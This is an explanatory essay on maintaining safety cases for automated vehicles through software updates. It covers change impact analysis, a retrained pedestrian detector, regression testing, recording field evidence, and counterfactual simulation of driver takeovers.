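# Arguing from Field Evidence That a Software Update Is Safe: Keeping a Safety Case Current over a Product's Life

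## What a safety case is and why a software update unsettles it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Chemical companies, armed forces and, more recently, makers of self-driving cars write them. The argument covers the product as it was when engineers examined it, but the manufacturer may change the software many times over the product's life. After each change, most of the operating experience comes from earlier versions. Standards bodies, statisticians and manufacturers disagree about how much that experience counts as evidence that the new version is safe.

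Safety cases began outside the car industry. British rules on major industrial hazards required chemical companies to write a report on each site, arguing that they had its risks under control. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the term "safety case" to these reports. In other industries, the push often came from a disaster. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, points to the work of Lord Cullen and Harold Gehman, who led the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

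The safety case is becoming a legal requirement for cars. The European Union already requires a safety argument before it approves an automated vehicle. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which uses a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

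### A small safety case

Take an automated truck that carries freight between two depots by motorway. Its makers did not design it to drive in heavy snow, but snow can start halfway through a journey, and they need to argue that the truck will cope. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through an argument of this type. Here is a cut-down version, with invented evidence:

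- Top claim: the truck poses no unreasonable risk when heavy snow begins to fall.
  - Sub-claim 1: the truck recognises heavy snow. Evidence: recordings from winter drives, on which the software's verdict matched the measured snowfall.
  - Sub-claim 2: once it recognises heavy snow, the truck pulls onto the hard shoulder and stops. Evidence: stopping trials on a closed track.
- Assumption: no traffic uses the hard shoulder.

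A safety case also has to explain why the evidence supports the claims. The reasoning here is that a truck that detects the snow and stops on the hard shoulder is out of the way of traffic, provided the assumption holds, and no longer has to drive in conditions beyond its design. Wagner and Carlan point out that such reasoning is usually inductive, so the evidence supports the top claim without proving it.

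If the assumption is wrong, the top claim can be false even when both sub-claims are true. Suppose the road authority opens the hard shoulder to traffic at busy hours. The truck recognises the snow, pulls onto the shoulder and stops exactly as it did on the test track, but it is now standing in a live lane. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium of vehicle makers, suppliers and academics, warns more generally that one organisation may rely on a false assumption about another's work, and that in road transport nobody has the job of checking that the assumptions fit together.

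Now suppose the manufacturer updates the truck's camera software so that it spots motorcyclists sooner. Nobody intended to change the snow detection, but the winter recordings tested the old camera software, and so did the stopping trials if the truck uses its cameras to find the shoulder. The safety case still relies on this evidence, even though the truck no longer runs the software that was tested. Wagner and Carlan say that such an outdated argument gives "a false sense of system safety", and they want engineers to revise the safety case after every change that bears on safety.

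### What counts as acceptably safe

Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A product is therefore safe when people judge the remaining risk acceptable, but sources differ on whose judgment counts. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", while Wagner and Carlan, who wrote their framework at a safety consultancy, say that what is acceptable depends on the organisation's "risk appetite". Society and the company selling the truck may well disagree, and the company decides whether its own update is good enough to ship.

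UN Regulation 157 and the EU's regulation 2022/1426 both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte et al., 2025). A manufacturer still has to turn "absence of unreasonable risk" into acceptance criteria, which are tests that a release can pass or fail, such as a predicted collision rate below a comparable human rate. In 2025, Waymo published the twelve criteria it uses but left the numerical targets out of the paper.

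Four documents supply most of the vocabulary and much of the method:

- ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning harm that follows when electronics or software malfunction, as when the truck's snow detector crashes.
- ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning harm that arises although nothing has broken, as when a working detector takes thick snow for fog.
- UL 4600 covers the safety case itself for autonomous products: what it has to address, how to assess it, and how to examine the effect of a change on it.
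- ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including a safety argument that engineers maintain through the system's whole life.

### Releases, demands and the operational profile

A release is a specific version of the software, approved for use on specified hardware and in specified conditions. Waymo approves a fixed configuration of hardware and software on a particular vehicle for a particular service, and its reviewers also consider the places and size of the planned deployment (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*). Unchanged code on a much larger fleet can therefore need a new approval decision. An over-the-air update is a new release that the manufacturer sends wirelessly to vehicles already in use.

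The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. The truck's ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snow.

Field evidence is data from a product in real use. It has to include the amount of operation without failures as well as the failures, because three failures in a thousand journeys is a much worse record than three in a million. Engineers often count operation in demands, which are occasions on which the system must act correctly. A demand can be as long as a trip or as short as an encounter with a school bus. The probability of failure per demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand.

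"Randomly chosen" depends on what the vehicle meets on the road. The operational profile is how often each kind of condition occurs in actual use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, write the relation as

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_i t_i\, q_i$$

where $t_i$ is the share of demands that are of type $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that the system fails on a demand of that type.

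A made-up example shows how much the profile matters. Suppose 99% of the truck's demands are ordinary ones, on which it fails once in a million, and 1% are sudden snow, on which it fails once in a thousand. It then fails about 11 times per million demands, and 10 of those failures are in snow. On a northern route where snow makes up 5% of demands, the same truck with the same software fails about 51 times per million, more than four times as often.

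So a new route changes the $t_i$, while an update changes the $q_i$, possibly all at once and by amounts the manufacturer does not know.

### Who is driving

A record of uneventful miles means little unless we know whether a person or the system was responsible for the driving. The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses the same levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes. At Levels 1 and 2, known as driver assistance, the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the human driver must stay "fully and continuously engaged". At Level 3, the system drives in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited domain, and anyone on board is a passenger.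 Driverless operation, such as a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, requires at least Level 4.

These levels describe the role the design assigns to each party, regardless of what people actually do. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person "still has the role of driver" despite neglecting it.

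A million crash-free miles at Level 2 are evidence about the software and the supervising driver together. If an update makes the software worse and drivers catch the extra mistakes, the crash record may not change. Without a driver, those same mistakes can become crashes. A supervised record can still support a claim that the software is safe without a driver, but only if the manufacturer can show what would have happened had drivers not intervened.

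### Why the old record neither transfers nor expires

Suppose the truck has handled 10,000 demands without a failure. Statistically, those demands are a sample from one process, which is this software operating in this mix of conditions. An update changes the software, so future demands will come from a different process, and the manufacturer's sample is no longer drawn from the process it wants to predict.

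One response to an update is to start again from zero. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, comes close to this. Salako and colleagues report that it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. For a product that changes often, this rule discards nearly everything the manufacturer has learned on the road. They think the rule is too strict. They accept that a small change can ruin reliability, but argue that this is rare and that the old record is therefore still relevant, "but a little less so". It is hard to put a number on "a little less". The lost evidence concerns them most for systems that must almost never fail, because the failure-free operation that anyone can collect is routinely too little to show that such systems are reliable enough, even before most of it is discarded.

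The opposite response is to keep counting as though the software had not changed. This assumes that the new release is at least as good as the old one, which is what the manufacturer has to show. Even a pure bug fix does not justify that assumption, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs and occasionally make a system less reliable.

Full reuse is not safe even when the assessor is confident that the new system is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who is certain of the improvement, starts from the beliefs that fitted the old system, and updates them on the new system's test results. The resulting assessment is too optimistic. Roughly, if the old system might have been terrible, the assessor starts by allowing that the new one might be too. A few passed tests rule that out, and the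 assessor's confidence rises sharply, even though a mediocre system could have passed the same tests.

An update also encourages a human bias. Loba and colleagues warn that people who gather evidence before they work out the argument tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias they connect with serious accidents in aviation. With an update, the manufacturer already holds a large and favourable record before anyone has asked what evidence the new release needs.

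### Prediction before release, observation after it

On the day of release, the manufacturer can only predict how the new software will perform in ordinary service, because it has no field evidence yet. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues distinguish between prospective and retrospective analysis. Prospective analysis estimates performance from simulation, closed courses and test driving on public roads, while retrospective analysis measures performance after deployment. They complain that people often confuse the two.

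Updates make the confusion easy because one number can serve both purposes. A low crash rate over the past year is an observation about the releases that were on the road that year. When the same figure is used to argue that next week's release is safe, it becomes part of a prediction, which also needs a reason to believe that the new software will behave like the old.

In 2023 Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described a review that combines results from the development of the current release with field data from earlier ones. They called the outcome a prediction of how the system will perform once deployed. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) likewise describes Waymo's acceptance criteria as predicted values until deployment. After deployment, Waymo monitors whether performance on the road matches the targets on which it based its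 approval.

Neither prediction nor observation is enough alone. A prediction is only as good as the resemblance between the simulator or test route and the real road, which can't be checked without later observation. Observation comes only after the public has borne the risk, and evidence about the worst outcomes accumulates very slowly. Favarò and colleagues expected to need years of driving for high confidence in measures such as collision counts, but a release that the manufacturer replaces after two months yields only two months of observation.

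Field data from earlier releases can still be useful after an update, however, because it tests the manufacturer's method of prediction. Wagner and Carlan propose continuously comparing predicted with actual values, using safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities tied to claims in the safety case. If a manufacturer's forecasts matched what happened on the road for five releases in a row, there is some reason to trust its forecast for the sixth, even though the software changed each time. The strength of that reason depends on whether the sixth change resembles the first five and on what the forecasts covered. Accurate forecasts of minor collisions provide little evidence about a failure too rare to have appeared in any of the five releases.

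## Finding what a change affects and updating the argument

A manufacturer that changes its software first has to find out which requirements, claims and evidence the change may affect. Engineers call this change impact analysis. ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both require it, and then require the safety case to be revised to match. No safety standard explains how to do either in practice, according to Cârlan, Gallina and Soima's literature review, *Safety Case Maintenance* (2021).

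### Kelly and McDermid's process

Much of that research builds on a process that Kelly and McDermid of the University of York published in 2001. Their paper, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. Safety cases at the time were mostly long text documents. Readers could not easily see which claims depended on which evidence, and writers often left out assumptions, so finding the effects of a change took "a significant amount of detective work".

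Their remedy was to draw the argument as a diagram, using the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Boxes stand for claims, evidence and context (such as assumptions and operating limits), and lines show what depends on what. An engineer can then follow a change along the lines, in five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case. It might be a design change, a new regulation, or operating data that contradict an earlier estimate.
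2. Find the boxes that the challenge hits directly.
3. Follow the damage through the diagram.
4. Choose a repair. The engineer can look for new evidence, weaken a requirement, or restrict the context, for instance by narrowing the operating limits.
5. Rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards, until every claim rests on evidence again.

The first step is difficult because an assumption in the safety case can become false without anyone modifying the product. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety case assumes that drivers will heed the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they learn to cancel it by reflex.

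In the third step, doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claim it supports, and from there to the claims above. Doubt about an assumption also spreads downwards, because the assumption applies to every claim beneath the one it is attached to. These rules deliberately pick out everything the change could affect, and an engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, since a wrong decision can hide the consequences of a change.

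Kelly and McDermid try the process on a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety case claims that the computer responds within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in timed tests was 2.4 seconds. Then somebody discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. This weakens the argument for the 5-second claim, but the tests still support it. The engineers could accept the weaker argument, but Kelly and McDermid prefer to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update the 2.7-second figure and leave the 5-second claim unchanged. Kelly and McDermid compare the margin that absorbs this change to a car's crumple zone.

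The example makes the method look better than it is, because the reactor's software never changed. If the manufacturer had updated it, the analysis and the tests would both have described the old version. Two independent kinds of evidence protect an argument against a mistake in one of them, but a single update can make both out of date.

### A retrained pedestrian detector

In an invented example, a driverless shuttle in a town centre has a camera that takes ten images a second. A neural network, the detector, draws a box around each pedestrian it detects. A second program, the tracker, links the boxes from one image to the next to follow each person. If the detector misses somebody in five images in a row, the tracker treats that person as gone and stops following them. The shuttle brakes only for people whom the tracker is following.

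The manufacturer retrains the detector on more images. The old detector missed a pedestrian in 2% of images, and the new one misses a pedestrian in 1%. It outputs boxes in the same format and at the same rate as before.

However, the errors now fall differently. The old detector's misses were scattered at random, so the chance of five in a row was

$$0.02^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

At ten images a second, that is about once in a year of continuously watching pedestrians. The new detector makes half as many errors as the old one, but its misses come in runs of ten, mostly when somebody steps out from behind a parked van. At a 1% miss rate, that means one run per thousand images, so the tracker loses a pedestrian about once every 100 seconds, which makes the new detector far more dangerous in this shuttle.

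The manufacturer does not know this yet, so it begins by describing the change. "Improved pedestrian detection" is too vague to trace, so the engineers list the new network, the images they added to its training data, and the parts of the shuttle that stayed the same.

Next they trace the change to requirements and hazards. The obvious ones are that the detector must find pedestrians and that the shuttle could hit someone it failed to see. A careful engineer would also ask which other components rely on the detector, and would find that the tracker does. The tracker is required to keep following a person through short gaps in detection, which makes sense only if the gaps are short.

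Then they mark the claims and evidence that the change touches, and decide what to redo:

| Evidence from the old release | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distances, measured by sending the brakes a test signal | Survives | The detector played no part, and the brakes are the same |
| Checks on the format and timing of the boxes | Rerun | The specification is the same, but the new network still has to meet it |
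| Labelled street recordings | Survive as test material | The labels are still correct, provided that nobody used the recordings for retraining |
| The old detector's scores on those recordings | Do not survive | They describe a network that the shuttle no longer uses |
| Simulations of the tracker with gaps of up to four images | Accurate, but no longer sufficient | The tracker behaves as before, but real gaps are now longer |
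| Trials in which the whole shuttle stops for a dummy | Rerun | It was the old detector that spotted the dummy |

The tracker simulations are the easiest evidence to misjudge. The tracker has not changed and every result in the simulation report is still true, so an engineer who looks only for changed components will keep this evidence and miss the hazard.

If the engineers do find the long gaps, they could retrain the detector again, keep the shuttle off streets with parked vans, or make the tracker remember a missing person for fifteen images instead of five. The longer memory would cover the gaps, but the shuttle might then brake for people who had already left, and the car behind might hit it. Kelly and McDermid warn of such side effects and put each repair through the same impact analysis as the original change.

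Revising the argument can mean adding claims as well as replacing old test results. The old safety case had no claim about how long gaps in detection could be. The new one needs a claim that the detector does not miss anybody for fifteen images in a row, with evidence from the retrained network. Loba and colleagues call this kind of addition an extension. They add that if the claim should have been there from the start, the company should also correct the template it uses for other safety cases.

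Finally, somebody who did not make the change reviews the revised case, including the "no impact" decisions. The company then baselines the case, which means freezing its argument, evidence and assumptions and tying them to one release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that the evidence carry timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions. Regulators have their own rules for identifying software versions. Baselines also help when a fleet runs more than one release at a time. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, point out that the manufacturer must then show that the different versions are safe around each other.

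### Why tracing fails

An engineer can often work out what a change to a conventional program does by reading the changed lines. This isn't possible with a retrained neural network, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, with no labels to show which ones help it detect, for example, people behind vans. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) say that even a small change in the training data may affect the network in ways that engineers cannot predict. They report that current practice would therefore require a full reassessment and a new safety case after every retraining.

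Engineers can already retrain part of a network while freezing the rest. To reduce the work of updating a safety case, Picardi and colleagues suggest that the parts of the case matching the frozen parts of the network could stay fixed too. This is more convincing for evidence about the training data than for evidence about the network's behaviour. If the manufacturer adds a thousand pictures to a million old ones, it has little reason to check the old labels again. But retraining even a small part of a network can change its output, which determines whether the shuttle brakes. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained network, and they expect the impact assessment to depend on human judgement.

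Interactions between changed and unchanged parts cause problems even without machine learning. Tracing can only follow links that somebody has recorded. The shuttle's documents specify the format of the boxes, but the tracker also depends on the pattern of the detector's mistakes, which engineers rarely write into an interface specification. Kelly and McDermid admit a similar gap in their diagrams, which do not show when one piece of evidence depends on another. For example, an analysis of how components fail may supply the numbers for a later calculation of how often the system fails. An engineer has to work out these links before using the diagram. A missed interaction can reach the road, as happened when Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a hazard around school buses.

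### What regression testing adds

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests on the new version to see whether anything has become worse. It can reveal an effect that nobody traced, because the tester does not need to know how the change caused it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend more regression testing to make up for poor traceability in learned components.

Whether it would catch the shuttle's problem depends on the tests. No number of separate still images can reveal a run of misses. The engineers would need to play continuous recordings, including some of people stepping out from behind vans, through the detector and tracker together.

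They would also need a suitable pass mark. Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained algorithm performs at the same level as the old one. If "level" means the average miss rate, the dangerous detector passes, because its rate is 1% and the old detector's is 2%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, warns against deploying an update merely because its average benchmark score has improved. For the shuttle, a better test would count how often the tracker loses somebody and report the results separately for dusk, rain, children and partly hidden people.

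The same framework suggests running targeted regression tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the system after changes to its core behaviour. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which changes are minor before seeing the results. The retrained detector looks like a minor change when judged by its interface. It would be safer to treat any retraining of a safety-critical network as a major change until tests of the whole system suggest otherwise.

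### How far tools can help

Kelly and McDermid thought their process was impractical to do by hand for anything beyond a trivial example. They built it into a program called the Safety Argument Manager, which shows engineers each box that a change might affect and leaves them to decide whether it does.

Many researchers have since tried to automate more of the work. The 2021 review by Cârlan and colleagues covered 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, which described 26 approaches. But they reported that safety engineers in industry still maintained their safety cases by hand, which was expensive and error-prone.

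Fifteen of the 26 approaches identified only the parts of the argument that a change affected directly. Most produced false alarms, and nine offered no guidance on how to update the safety case. Only two could quantify the impact of a change. One of those worked only for hardware failure rates, and the papers on the other did not explain how to do the calculation.

None of the approaches dealt with a changed assumption about the operating environment. For example, if an automated truck was going to stop on the hard shoulder and the road authority opens the shoulder to traffic, an engineer has to search by hand for every claim that depends on the old assumption and check it.

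The reviewers also judged accuracy by how few false alarms each approach raised, and had no separate measure of how many real effects it missed. False alarms waste engineers' time, but a missed effect can put a dangerous release on the road. The review is therefore better evidence of how much work these tools save than of how far they can be trusted.

#### Arguments linked to engineering models

A safety case is easier to check when its claims are connected to the models that engineers already keep, such as lists of hazards and requirements. In *Checkable Safety Cases* (2020), Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues proposed claims of fixed types, each linked to an item in such a model. With these links, software warns engineers when they add a hazard that the argument has no claim about, and it finds claims that still refer to deleted requirements. It can also flag test results that are older than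 the design they describe.

The paper illustrates the idea with a driver assistance system for crossing intersections. The checks cover only the linked claims, so a person still has to read any claims written in ordinary prose. They also compare documents only with one another, so they can't find an effect that is missing from all the documents. For the shuttle, they could flag the detector's test results as out of date, but they would not warn about the tracker unless somebody had modelled its dependence on short gaps.

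Two proposals from 2022 deal with machine learning more directly. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, which covers emergency braking for a driverless factory vehicle, turns each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula. A search of the argument then shows which evidence no longer holds. This would catch the shuttle's fault if the measurements included the longest run of missed images, but not if the average were the only measurement.

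Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, present a semi-automatic method that starts from changes in the inputs a network has to handle, traces them to the datasets and performance requirements, and recommends what to do about them. They demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving, but only for arguments that the developers had used enough data. In the invented shuttle example, pedestrians behave as they did before, but the network's mistakes have changed.

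#### Workflows that regenerate evidence

Other tools mark the old results as out of date and also rerun the tests. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, tried this on an automated valet parking system, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone and the car parks itself. The main safety requirement was that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving.

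The researchers rewrote the argument as a set of logical rules. Each rule lists what a claim needs, which may be other claims or the output of a testing program. Running the rules produces either a complete case or a report of the step that failed.

In the example update, the requirements change. The software works out from the rules that four claims depend directly on the requirements, and it always re-establishes those. Five more claims depend on the requirements indirectly, and the software can skip these if re-establishing the first four produces nothing new. This could save a great deal of testing when updates are frequent.

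The study was preliminary. It connected only one testing program, which searches simulated traffic for situations in which the car fails, and left the other tools for future work. Engineers had to write the rules and check them by hand, so any dependency they overlooked would also be missing from every later update. Sorokin and colleagues did not establish how confident anyone could be that the search had found all the failures, so a rerun can produce newer evidence that is no stronger than the evidence it replaces.

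In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) made a mathematical model of a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. When an engineer edits the list of properties that the robot must have, such as stopping at a critical radiation level, their software checks the model again and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument. Only an edit to the list triggers this update, so the software would miss a change to the robot's own code. They have built only the design stage of their framework so far, and they leave automated change impact analysis and learned components to future work.

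### What has changed since the review

More methods exist than in 2021, but they are still narrow. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) compares several of the newer ones. According to the paper, one relies on people to weed out false alarms, and another works only with a particular argument template for machine learning. The paper's own method is more general, but it works on arguments in a formal notation, which excludes much of what companies write.

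It is harder to say whether industrial practice has changed, because two recent descriptions of it rely on earlier publications rather than new evidence. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering around safety cases, says that engineers manage the impact of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of what depends on what, but it takes this from an earlier study. Abeywickrama and colleagues (2025) describe maintenance as largely manual, citing the 2021 review.

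Loba and colleagues, mostly university researchers but two from industry, wrote in 2026 that, in their experience, many people in the car industry still treat the safety argument as something to complete after the other work is done. Nouri (2026) writes in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, a doctoral thesis carried out with Volvo Cars, that every software update must go through rigorous safety processes and that this may slow releases. Nouri built a prototype in which several language models carry out the hazard analysis, one of the earliest stages of those processes.

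Faster hazard analysis would help a company that already keeps its argument current. But a company that writes the argument last may never have recorded the links that an engineer or a tool would need to follow when the next update arrives.

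## Collecting field evidence that can support a claim

Manufacturers use impact analysis to find which evidence an update has put out of date. Some of the replacement evidence has to come from vehicles on the road. Engineers cannot go back and add data the vehicles did not record, so they have to choose what to record before they know every claim the data will have to support. For example, if the log of a near-collision omits the software version, they cannot work out a year later whether the incident counts against the current release.

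### What to record

A usable record contains at least:

- the software version and the hardware it ran on
- the operating conditions, such as road type, weather, light and speed
- the exposure, meaning all the miles, hours or encounters, including the uneventful ones
- the outcomes and how severe they were
- near misses
- human interventions, with sensor recordings from before and after each one.

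A count of incidents can't be turned into a rate without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, provides an example with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system. On North American highways, cars using FSD had 29 major collisions (ones that set off an airbag or similar restraint) in the first ten months of 2024, and 142 in the same months of 2025. Most of that increase reflects more driving, since the distance grew from 288 million miles to 1,206 million. The rate went from 0.101 to 0.118 per million miles, a difference that chance could easily explain.

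The exposure also has to match the claim. A claim about school buses needs a count of encounters with school buses, because a billion motorway miles may contain hardly any.

Operating conditions matter because drivers choose where to use a system. Highways account for 63% of FSD's miles, against 46% for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Highways also have fewer collisions per mile. According to Tesla's figures, FSD's rate of major collisions is 61% below the manual rate when all roads are pooled. It would be 48% below if FSD kept its own rate on each type of road but drove the same mix of roads as the manual drivers. Tesla avoids the distortion from pooling by reporting each road type separately, but says it cannot yet do the same for weather, time of day or traffic across its whole fleet.

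Combining data from different software versions causes a similar problem. On small local roads in Europe, Tesla's test cars made 37 automatic emergency stops in 54,000 miles, slightly more per mile than customers' cars made when driven manually. The test cars changed from version 13 to version 14 during that period, so the combined rate is not a measurement of either version.

A record must also show whether a count of zero means that no events occurred or that the product did not record them. Tesla's older cars without active safety features do not log minor collisions, yet Tesla's tables list zero minor collisions for them in 160 million North American miles and give confidence intervals around the zeros.

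The definition of an outcome can also leave events out of the count. Tesla counts a minor collision when a car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h loses only about 1 km/h from the impact, so it could injure someone without reaching the threshold. Waymo has used a much broader definition that includes a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked car, so comparing the two companies' raw counts would be meaningless.

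Near misses are useful because they are common. On North American highways in the first ten months of 2025, FSD cars had about 260 automatic emergency brakings for every major collision, so a change in the braking rate would show up much sooner than a change in the collision rate. But near misses alone would have overstated the reduction in major collisions. Compared with manual driving, FSD had 73% fewer emergency brakings per highway mile but only 45% fewer major collisions. On local roads, the reductions were 84% and 40%. An update could also change the relationship between the two rates, for instance by making the car brake earlier in situations that rarely lead to a crash.

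### Where the data come from

Manufacturers combine several sources of field evidence. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), one of the few recent accounts of industrial practice, is an interview study of companies that test automated vehicles. It found that different test environments produce different kinds of evidence and do not replace one another. Sources of field data complement one another in the same way.

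| Source | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless operation | How the software performs with no driver to rescue it | The release must already be on the road |
| Supervised operation | How the software behaves in control of a car in real traffic | Nobody sees what would have happened after a takeover |
| Shadow mode, in which new software runs without controlling the vehicle | What the new software would have decided | The decisions have no consequences to observe |
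| Complaints | Problems that engineers did not think to look for | No exposure, and people report only what they notice |
| Police and insurance reports | Outcomes that outsiders recorded, which help in comparisons with human drivers | Many minor contacts and nearly all near misses are absent |
| Replay of logged events in simulation | How a new release handles situations that earlier releases met | The recording stops being a guide once the new release acts differently |

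Complaints cannot be used to estimate how often a failure happens, but they can refute a claim that it never happens. If the safety case includes the claim that the car always stops for school buses, one reliable report of a car that did not stop is enough to refute it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme that gathers reports from riders, employees, suppliers and the public. Engineers are on call around the clock to review urgent reports, and they can take all or part of the fleet off the road.

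Replay is especially attractive after an update because engineers can test a new release on old recordings before it has driven any miles. But they may already have used those recordings to improve the software. Waymo, for example, adds takeovers to a library of test scenarios. Good results on that library show that the developers fixed known problems, but they are much weaker evidence of how the software will handle new ones.

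### Judging an event that somebody prevented

When a trained operator takes over from the software, the operator may have prevented a collision or interrupted a manoeuvre that would have ended safely. The recording shows only what happened after the takeover. To judge the software, engineers have to run a counterfactual simulation of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, published the results of this method for 6.1 million supervised miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. It works as follows:

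1. Start the simulated car with the position, speed and acceleration that the real car had just before the takeover. Give the recorded sensor data to the software version that was driving at the time.
2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would respond, including a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving.
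4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from what collided, how fast and at what angle.

The third step is needed because other people reacted to the operator's driving. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

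More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Including 65,000 driverless miles, the study reported 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts that the simulation predicted would have been worse without the operator, so counting only real contacts would have given 20 events instead of 47. Five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag deployed or would have deployed, were also simulated, so the evidence on serious collisions depended largely on the model.

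#### How much depends on the model

One of those five happened late at night, when a car in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo vehicle. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle brakes to a stop and the other car hits it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too tired or impaired to react. An alert driver might have avoided the collision.

That assumption counted against Waymo, but others could work in its favour. The published results use a model that gives one response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. Where the modelled driver brakes in time, a real one might have been looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can determine whether a simulation ends in contact, and that modelling a range of responses is possible but more complex.

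The second step could also miss a collision. If an operator takes over and sounds the horn, a driver who was about to pull out might stay put. The recording would then show a stationary car, the simulated Waymo would pass it without touching, and the event would count as harmless, even though the driver might have pulled out without the horn. The method would not apply the behaviour model here, because it uses the model only when the paths overlap.

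Engineers can test parts of the simulator directly. Webb and colleagues report that Waymo compares its simulated braking with real hard braking on a closed course. The comparison supports the simulator's model of the car, but not its model of other drivers. Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive" and expect that better models may change some outcomes.

For a product that changes often, the simulator needs a version number too. If a manufacturer updates its driving software and its simulator in the same month, either change could cause a fall in simulated collisions. Rerunning the old release's takeovers in the new simulator would help separate the two effects. Schwall and colleagues deliberately did not run Waymo's newest software on the 2019 takeovers for their results, because that software had benefited from lessons from those events.

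### Why the type of failure matters

A log may record that the software failed without recording how it failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that this missing detail can make a weak safety claim look strong.

Their example is a monitor that checks each plan the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when a plan is safe (a false alarm) or by allowing an unsafe plan (a miss).

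The log should record the monitor's version, its inputs and the driving conditions for each decision. An assessor then selects one set of conditions, such as dry daytime driving in a city at 10 to 15 metres per second with software version 5.2. In the paper's sample log, a decision made at 15.1 metres per second falls outside this set.

Engineers next decide what the monitor should have done, using a rule they fixed in advance. If the monitor allowed the plan, the recording can often show whether the plan was safe. If it intervened, the car never carried out the plan, so engineers have to simulate the plan to determine whether the intervention was necessary or a false alarm.

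An invented example log contains 50,000 decisions by the monitor, of which 49,996 are correct, two are false alarms and two are misses. In one entry, the car is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor intervenes, but the simulation shows that the plan was safe, so this is a false alarm. Two decisions later, at 20.9 metres, the monitor allows a plan that turns out to be unsafe, which is a miss. A less detailed log would record only that the monitor failed four times.

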